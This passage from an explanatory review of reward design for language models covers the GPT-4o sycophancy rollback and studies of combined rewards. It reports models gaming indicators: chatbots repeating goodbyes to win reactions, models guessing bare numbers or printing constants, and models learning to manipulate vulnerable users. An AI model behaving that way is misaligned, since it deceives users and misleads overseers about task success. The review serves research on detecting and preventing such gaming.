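The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. They also note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

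After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

### Gaps in the causal account

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use information from earlier conversations, and the freshness of its training data. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the approval signal.

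Such a comparison would need more than one extra model. If the changes did harm only in combination, adding the approval signal alone to the old recipe might show no effect. Testing every combination of the three named changes would require eight versions of the model, each measured for sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The report draws on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It does not describe an experiment that supports the finding.

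Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs data first entered the reward in April, that change to the reward cannot have caused the flattery in March. The data may have influenced earlier models in another way, since OpenAI says it uses such feedback to teach its models how to apply its principles.

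### Changing only the weight on approval

The closest published experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji, or "love reaction". About 0.1% of replies received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward scored its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each task counted in training.

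| Weight on love reactions | Helpfulness share of total weight | Love reactions in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The live test covered at least a million prompts per version. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%.

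The farewells are a clear case of a gamed indicator. Users often give a love reaction at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight on love reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. A test that counted only love reactions would have ranked this version first. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words.

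The experiment shows that a larger weight on approval can lower helpfulness and encourage gaming, even when the other weights stay the same. The replies became more cheerful, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims or praised bad ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that approval causes sycophancy.

Another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and seldom give one to a clarifying question. They therefore used predicted approval only to help select example answers for training, rather than training on it directly. They could also check their reward models against live engagement. In one release, a reward model scored the new chatbot's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less.

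Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

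### When a reward favours agreement

A mathematical account explains how a small difference in reward can become a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that raises the reward while penalising distance from the starting model. For two possible answers, their formula implies

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward difference)

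Here the reward difference is the flattering answer's reward minus the candid one's, and β is the strength of optimisation. In the invented example, an approval weight of 0.6 gives a difference of 0.1. If the starting model flatters half the time, training raises that to 73% with β at 10 and to 99% with β at 50. With an approval weight of 0.2, the difference is −0.1, and training with β at 10 lowers the rate of flattery to 27%.

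The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement received the higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

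These reward models were trained on comparisons between answers, not on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, because they may themselves believe the mistake in the question.

### Flattery from other sources

Human preferences may favour agreement less than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap depended on the source of the ratings. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of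 the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

The same study supports memory as another possible cause. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. OpenAI had said memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Sycophancy can also begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at successive stages of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier training on example answers.

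Where sycophancy originates in training may depend on the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Even the versions with no training as assistants deferred to a claim placed in the question. Abandoning a correct answer after the user objected was largely absent from those versions but appeared in every version with further training.

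Neither study tested a reward based on thumbs data, so a strong approval signal could still have made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But their results make it less likely that such a signal was the only source of the sycophancy.

### Adding sycophancy to the reward

OpenAI later changed the indicators as well as the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model.

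OpenAI does not say whether this test used a different scoring method from the reward, so the two may again share an indicator. If they do, a model could learn to avoid whatever the scorer recognises as flattery and still go along with users in subtler ways. Early measurements on live traffic, instead of a fixed set of conversations, also showed that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, but OpenAI does not say who or what judged the replies.

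## Language models rewarded for correct answers and for brevity or speed

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of combined rewards than the ChatGPT update does, because a program can check a final answer against the known one and measure the length of the working exactly. Li and colleagues trained a model of four billion parameters by simply adding a reward for correct answers and a reward for short working. Given four attempts at each problem, the model solved about a third as many problems as it did when they rewarded only correctness, although the measurements of correctness and length were both accurate.

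Correctness is the primary reward here. Brevity is an auxiliary reward, which means a reward for a desirable side quality.

### Comparing each answer with its group

The experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. PPO, the method behind the better network-slicing agents, trains a second network to estimate returns. GRPO does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the others:

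advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

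Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a reward of 100 for a correct answer instead of 1 would leave every advantage above unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division favours questions on which the answers vary little. Without the division, however, the model learns less from hard questions that it only occasionally gets right.

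### A model with three actions

To explain why accuracy fell, Li and colleagues reduce the choice to three actions. The null action earns neither reward. The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally the primary one. The primary-favouring action, such as working the problem through, usually earns the primary reward.

Two numbers describe a problem. The compatibility, η, is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and is the same for the guess and the careful attempt. The success rate, ρ, is the chance that a careful attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. The table shows the outcomes when η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, with each reward worth 1.

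| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Short guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Careful attempt | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 |

The guess has the higher average because it always earns something, whereas the careful attempt earns nothing 9% of the time. In general, the guess's average is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of one reward. The two averages are equal only if careful attempts never fail or every answer earns both rewards.

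The theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning one that gives the same result if they are swapped, provided it gives more for one reward than for none and never less for two than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the model choose the auxiliary-favouring action every time, whatever it did at the start.

In one calculation, the model initially chooses the careful attempt 45% of the time and the guess 5% of the time. Careful attempts become more common at first because they are better than doing nothing and the model samples them often. Guesses then overtake them and reach 99% of choices after about 10,000 updates. If the true objective weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the model's final true score is 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always making the careful attempt.

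Both indicators are sound in this example, so the equal weights cause the reward hacking. Whether it occurs depends on the problem's difficulty. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing is the wrong choice only if ρ is above one ninth. On harder problems, where ρ is below one ninth, the short guess is the better option under those weights.

The theorem describes average updates over unlimited time, and the takeover can be slow. In one case with a compatibility of 0.8, it took a million updates.

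### Short answers and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained real language models. For their main maths experiments, they used the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and hard problems from Big-Math, a public collection. Each run lasted 500 training steps, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 1,498 new problems. They report pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

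Answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) earned the brevity reward. Short correct solutions exist, so the two goals are compatible. In a second experiment, any answer whose final number was negative earned the auxiliary reward, though only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. This reward imitates a fault in an automatic grader, so an agent that pursues it is exploiting a faulty indicator, whereas the brevity reward correctly measures brevity.

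The table compares ways of combining the rewards. The gate in the last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which counts the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity: pass@4 | 1.7B, brevity: tokens | 4B, brevity: pass@4 | 4B, brevity: tokens | 1.7B, negative: pass@4 | 4B, negative: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
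| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Reward only if both succeed | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, both models stopped showing their working and wrote only a final number. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1 in eight tokens. When trained on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. Allowing the 4B model four attempts instead of one raised its score only from 0.207 to 0.220 (pass@4), so it was mostly repeating the same guess.

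The 4B model still scored higher after this collapse than before training. The original model averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of its answers before they reached a result. A developer who compared the trained model only with the original would see an improvement and miss that training on correctness alone gave a higher score.

Rewarding only answers that are both short and correct also failed. The theorem does not cover this rule, because a short answer earns nothing unless it is correct. But a long correct answer also earns nothing, while a short guess is occasionally right, so the model again learned to guess.

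Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed with the brevity reward on both the 1.7B and 4B models. With the negative-answer reward, they failed only on the 1.7B model. The researchers also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every version eventually gave negative answers nearly all the time.

The 4B model's good result might not have lasted through longer training. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, equal weights with the negative-answer reward matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run. Single-attempt accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training.

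The usual KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the original, didn't solve the problem either, because a weak penalty allowed the same collapse and a strong one kept the models from learning much. A multiplier rule failed in all four Qwen maths tests, even though it cut the auxiliary weight to zero about twenty steps after the auxiliary behaviour passed its target rate.

### Fast programs that solve nothing

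In programming, the primary reward goes to code that passes all its tests. Li and colleagues drew 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems from an existing collection, DeepCoder. They added a large input to each problem and kept only those where a human solution needed at least 10 milliseconds of processor time on that input.

One auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other went to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table gives pass@4.

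| Training reward | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal weights | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

With equal weights, both models ended below their starting point. Many of their programs printed a constant without reading the input. The running times were measured accurately, but these programs were very fast because they did almost no work.

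The gate kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. With only 185 test problems, the gap between 0.355 and 0.325 could easily be due to chance. Average running time under the 60-millisecond reward fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the smaller model and from 486 to 434 for the larger. These gains are modest, but in one example the model replaced a slow nested loop with a better algorithm.

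### Why a small weight may not help

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the effect of a 0.1 weight on brevity depends on the other answers in the group. Before standardisation the weight looks cautious, because a short wrong answer earns a ninth as much as a long correct one. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight answers.

| Group | Weights (correctness, brevity) | Long correct answer | Short wrong answer |
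|---|---|---|---|
| One long and correct, one short and wrong, six long and wrong | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Same group | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.63 | −0.08 |
| One short and wrong, seven long and wrong | 0.5, 0.5 | n/a | 2.65 |
| Same group | 0.9, 0.1 | n/a | 2.65 |
| Same group | 0.999, 0.001 | n/a | 2.65 |

In the first group, the smaller weight works as intended. The correct answer gets a large positive advantage and the short guess gets a slightly negative one. In the second group, no answer is correct, so only brevity affects the rewards. The short answer earns the brevity weight w, the mean reward is w/8, and the standard deviation is about 0.33w. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the short answer gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would in a group rewarded for correctness alone.

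The figure of 2.65 comes from a standard deviation formula that divides by eight. Another common formula divides by seven, which gives 2.47. *OR Else* (2026) describes how GRPO also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This constant would weaken the effect only if the brevity weight were about as small.

Groups without a correct answer are common when problems are hard. The original Qwen models answered about 5% to 7% of the test problems correctly on a single attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight answers in a group are wrong 66% of the time, compared with about 0.4% of the time if it has a 50% chance.

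Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be, relative to the primary weight, for the three-action model to settle on careful attempts. In these calculations, no answer can earn both rewards.

| Success rate of careful attempts | Highest safe ratio, careful attempts common at the start | Highest safe ratio, guesses common at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any ratio below 1 | Any ratio below 1 |
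| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

When the success rate was 0.2 or lower, even a ratio of one to a thousand led to guessing from both starting points. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for most of them can still train the model to guess on the rest. The last column also suggests that a ratio that was safe at the start of a run may become unsafe later, once guesses are common.

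Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out the division, should make small weights more useful. In the three-action model, it settles on careful attempts from any starting point whenever the weight ratio is below the success rate. A ratio of one ninth would then be safe on problems with a success rate above 11%. The experiments with Dr. GRPO don't test this prediction because they used equal weights, and with those it collapsed on both Qwen models.

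A small reward can also dominate training in a more realistic system. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that received a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for following the required format. The format score rose steadily during training, while correctness fluctuated without improving. When the developers gave the format reward only for correct answers, both scores rose.

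### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' method, trust-anchored gating, has the same structure. One reward is the anchor, and no answer earns anything without it. For a single auxiliary reward, the formula is

reward = anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

Both rewards are 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The researchers set λ to 1, so a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. If a group has no correct answers, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing, whereas a weighted sum would teach it to be brief.

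A second theorem shows that, with the primary reward as the anchor, GRPO's average update leads the three-action model to the careful attempt from any starting point. This holds for any positive λ, provided careful attempts sometimes succeed and not every answer earns both rewards. In practice, the size of the bonus mattered little, and the 1.7B model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 over a sixteen-fold range of λ.

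Other researchers have found that similar gates help. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that applying a length reward only to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than applying it to all answers. *H²R* (2026) rewards good intermediate steps as well as correct answers in mathematics. Accuracy was 45.65% when wrong answers earned nothing for their steps, 41.30% when they earned partial credit, and 39.13% with no gate.

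Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy even with the gate. Compared with correctness-only training, the gate shortened the 4B model's answers by 44% but lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. Single-attempt accuracy, which matters more to a user who sees one answer, fell from 0.503 to 0.438.

The gate also neither rewards nor penalizes brevity in wrong answers, so the model may give up sooner on problems it can't solve. With correctness-only training, about 7% of the 1.7B model's answers were both short and wrong, compared with 39% with the gate. Giving up sooner saves computing time, but it leaves out working that might have revealed the mistake to a reader.

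The gate was less clearly better on Meta's Llama models. With the negative-answer reward, equal weights reduced pass@4 to about 0.08 on both models tested, while the gate kept it near 0.94. With the brevity reward, however, the 8B model trained on equal weights learned to reason within the 128-token limit. Its single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.627 for the gate and 0.766 for correctness alone. A model that can reason briefly may therefore avoid the collapse.

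### Choosing the anchor by training on each reward alone

A developer usually knows which reward matters most and can make it the anchor. When this is unclear, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy moves from the original. The reward that moves its copy least becomes the anchor.

The idea is that a shortcut, such as a bare number with no working, is text the original model would almost never write. The researchers take answers from the trained copy and calculate the KL divergence per token, which measures how much more likely each token is under the copy than under the original. On the 1.7B model, it was 3.47 after training on brevity and 0.29 after training on correctness. Training on correctness gave the smaller value in all eight combinations of Qwen model and auxiliary reward, by a factor of 2.8 to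 23.

The answers have to come from the trained copy, because the original model seldom uses the shortcut and the measure would barely detect it. With the original model's answers, the test would have pointed to brevity as the anchor for the 4B model.

The test requires one extra short run per reward. Each run uses smaller batches, so it processes about 8% as much data as the main training. A small change in the model doesn't prove that a reward is important or trustworthy. A reward that the model never earned would leave the model unchanged, so the test would select that reward.

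Li and colleagues list this uncertainty among the limits of their work. The theory covers only two rewards, each all or nothing, and the method assumes that one goal comes first. An assistant that has to be both helpful and safe may have no single goal that comes first. The researchers also used only synthetic auxiliary rewards, chosen so that they knew in advance whether a correct answer could earn both rewards. A developer's brevity reward might fall gradually with length instead of having a cut-off at 200 tokens.

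### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a less artificial setting. Verma trained a model of four billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- the overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1 (the F1 score)
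- a reward for answers supported by the passages it had retrieved
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed commands

After 500 training steps, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of questions outside its training set. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but that average had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, and the agent's answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

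Verma says reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1,302, but these figures show that accuracy had fallen at least 300 steps earlier. At step 1,000 the agent seemed to be behaving well, since the retrieved text supported about 88% of its answers and it made about one search per question. But some questions require a second search to follow up the first, so the agent may have been skipping searches it needed.

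Verma concludes that new weights would only have moved the problem, because the agent could earn the side rewards without being right. The repaired reward is

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the four other parts)

where σ(F1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F1)). The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike Li and colleagues' gate, it opens gradually, so a partly correct answer earns part of the bonus. Verma argues that this gives the agent a useful signal as it approaches the right answer.

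The gate also multiplies the three penalties, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer is not penalized further, however many searches it made. For web agents, Verma recommends leaving penalties for malformed or unsafe actions outside the gate. *LexiHorizon* (2026) divides its search agent's reward this way, adding a bonus for extra searching only if the answer earns some credit, but always subtracting penalties for bad formatting and repetition.

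In a later comparison, an agent trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse, which weakens the evidence that the gate cured the collapse. An agent trained on the F1 score alone collapsed after about 600 steps and made far too many searches, so the side rewards also helped. Verma warns that early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, and that two later tests with 500 questions per dataset gave the best agent average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Small differences in score between versions are therefore unreliable.

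A gate can't help a model that almost never succeeds, because the gate then withholds nearly all the side rewards. Verma suggests training such a model on example answers first or giving it partial credit.

### Subtracting penalties for known tricks

A developer who knows how a model cheats can penalise that behaviour directly. Bin Tarek and Beheshti did this for multiple-choice medical questions in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025). They told the models to reason in one marked section and answer in another. Some responses put the answer in the reasoning section with no reasoning, and others put the reasoning before that section.

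Their reward is

reward = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. A language model detects early answers by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

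They trained two models of three billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same collection and 200 from another. The comparison model was trained the same way but without the two penalties. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke the format rules.

| Model and test questions | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties |
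|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same collection | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other collection | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same collection | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other collection | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly reduced violations by the Qwen model. The Llama results are inconclusive, because with 200 questions, differences of around five percentage points could be due to chance. In a survey, 15 people preferred the responses of the Llama model trained with penalties to those of the original model. The survey did not include the version trained without penalties, so it doesn't isolate the penalties' effect.

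Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained with REINFORCE, subtracting an expected reward but not dividing by the spread of rewards within a group, so the penalties keep their chosen sizes. GRPO does divide by that spread, so if seven of eight wrong answers incurred the same penalty, the eighth would get an advantage of 2.65 however small the penalty was. Rewarding a wrong answer for following the format would do less harm than rewarding a short guess, because a model can follow the format and still answer correctly.

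The violation rate is calculated with the same phrase matching and word count that set the penalties. A model that learned to reveal its answer in words the phrase matching misses would avoid the penalty and also score well on the test. Doctors could check for this by reading a sample of the reasoning without seeing the scores.

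## Language models whose reward weights adapt during training

Li and colleagues' gate stops a language model from earning side rewards with wrong answers, but it only works if one reward clearly takes priority. Other researchers keep the weighted sum. Some of them standardise each reward separately before adding them, and others use a formula to update the weights during training.

### Standardising each reward before adding

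GRPO adds up each answer's rewards before standardising the totals within a group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this order can erase differences between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers, A and B, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. The table shows B's advantage. A's is the same number with the opposite sign.

| A earns | B earns | Totals | B's advantage, adding first (GRPO) | B's advantage, standardising first (GDPO) |
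|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correctness | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Nothing | Correctness and brevity | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Brevity | Correctness | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The figures use the standard deviation formula that divides by one less than the number of answers.)

With GRPO, B gets the same advantage whether it beats A on one reward or on both. GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward and then adds them:

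advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂

The means and standard deviations come from the group. The last step standardises the sums across the whole batch of questions, so that updates do not grow as developers add rewards.

GDPO can still give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. In the last row of the table, a short wrong answer ties with a long correct one, B, because B gains as much on correctness as it loses on brevity. With equal weights, the standardised scores also cancel in a group of three answers where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give this group non-zero advantages.

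### How this changes the weights

Standardising gives rarer successes more weight, so it also shifts the balance between the rewards. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and four are short. The standard deviations are then 0.33 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, so if the stated weights are equal, being correct counts 1.5 times as much as being short. The ratio reverses if four answers are correct and one is short.

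When all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, GRPO gives the short one an advantage of 2.65, however small the brevity weight. GDPO fixes this by normalizing the score within the group before multiplying it by the weight. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answer gets about 0.26, compared with 2.65 for the only correct answer in another group. GDPO's last step divides both by the same number, which preserves their ratio.

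The weights had less effect than a developer might expect. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on one hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit. The researchers attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily weakened adherence.

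### Results in mathematics, tool use and code

The hard test was AIME, an American school competition. The table shows accuracy and the share of answers over the limit when both rewards have equal weights.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over-long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
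| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter and reduced the accuracy of all three models, though GDPO reduced it less. GDPO's advantage was less consistent on the other problem sets. Across three models and five problem sets, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. For the 7B model, giving the length reward only for correct answers helped more than switching methods. Combining this change with GDPO raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit.

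In the tool-use test, a model had to call the right software functions in the right format. Over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, but the model never learned the format. One likely reason is that correctness was scored from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated the sum.

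On programming tasks, the model was rewarded for the share of tests passed and, for fully correct programs only, brevity. GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and broke the length limit less often.

These tests used new problems with checkable answers, so the gains in accuracy are real. But none of them included a reward with a known fault, and standardising a faulty score leaves the fault in place. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple encountered this problem with image captions. *BalCapRL* rewards a caption for the share of its claims that are right, how much of a reference caption it covers, and good language. A model can raise its coverage by writing far too much, or its share of right claims by writing very little. The researchers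 used GDPO's standardisation, but added a separate rule that cancels the language reward when a caption is too long or too short relative to the reference. The full method did well on benchmarks outside the reward. On one that measures how useful captions are for answering questions, their smallest model's score rose from 70.0 to 75.0.

### Weights that follow progress and gradients

GDPO's stated weights stay fixed during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two rules that adjust reward weighting at every training step. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning.

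One rule rewards progress on the Pareto front. A person sets the weights, and after each step the program scores the model on validation questions and calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new scores enlarge the hypervolume of the earlier ones. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

The multiplier is 0.5 when there is no progress and approaches 2 when there is a lot. It scales all the weights equally, so it changes the size of the training updates but not the trade-off between objectives. With GRPO it should have no effect, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number cancels out in the standardisation. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report a difference with GRPO, with an accuracy of 0.850 against 0.832 under one set of weights. Either their software departs from the published algorithm or a gap of this size can arise by chance. With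 REINFORCE, accuracy rose under two of the three sets of weights and fell under the third.

The other rule needs no weights from a person. The gradient of a reward is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that reward fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The rule updates each weight as follows, then rescales them all to add up to one:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × e^(c × Iᵢ)

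Iᵢ is the dot product of reward i's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and c sets how fast the weights change. A reward gains weight if the model can still improve on it quickly and doing so helps the other rewards. Suppose c is 0.1, both weights are 0.5, and the gradients are (2, 0) for correctness and (−1, 1) for brevity. Their sum is (1, 1), so I is 2 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and the correctness weight rises to 0.55.

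In the experiment, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the resulting models averaged an accuracy of 0.836, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.980. Three sets of fixed weights gave about the same accuracy but used at least 831 tokens per answer. However, in the paper's other experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule, fixed weights of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 each on conciseness and clarity did almost as well, with an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.970. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the adaptive weights. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on two other models, where shortening answers always reduced accuracy.

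Neither rule can detect when a model is gaming an indicator. If a model learns to exploit the clarity score, its validation scores rise, the hypervolume grows and the multiplier increases. An exploit that is easy to learn also tends to produce a large gradient. If the gradients were (0.5, 0) for correctness and (0, 3) for an exploitable reward, one update with the same settings would give the exploitable reward 71% of the weight. The evaluation used the same three measures as the reward. Accuracy is a sound measure because the program checks answers against known solutions, but nobody independently judged whether the reasoning was clear.

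### Weights that follow the spread of each reward

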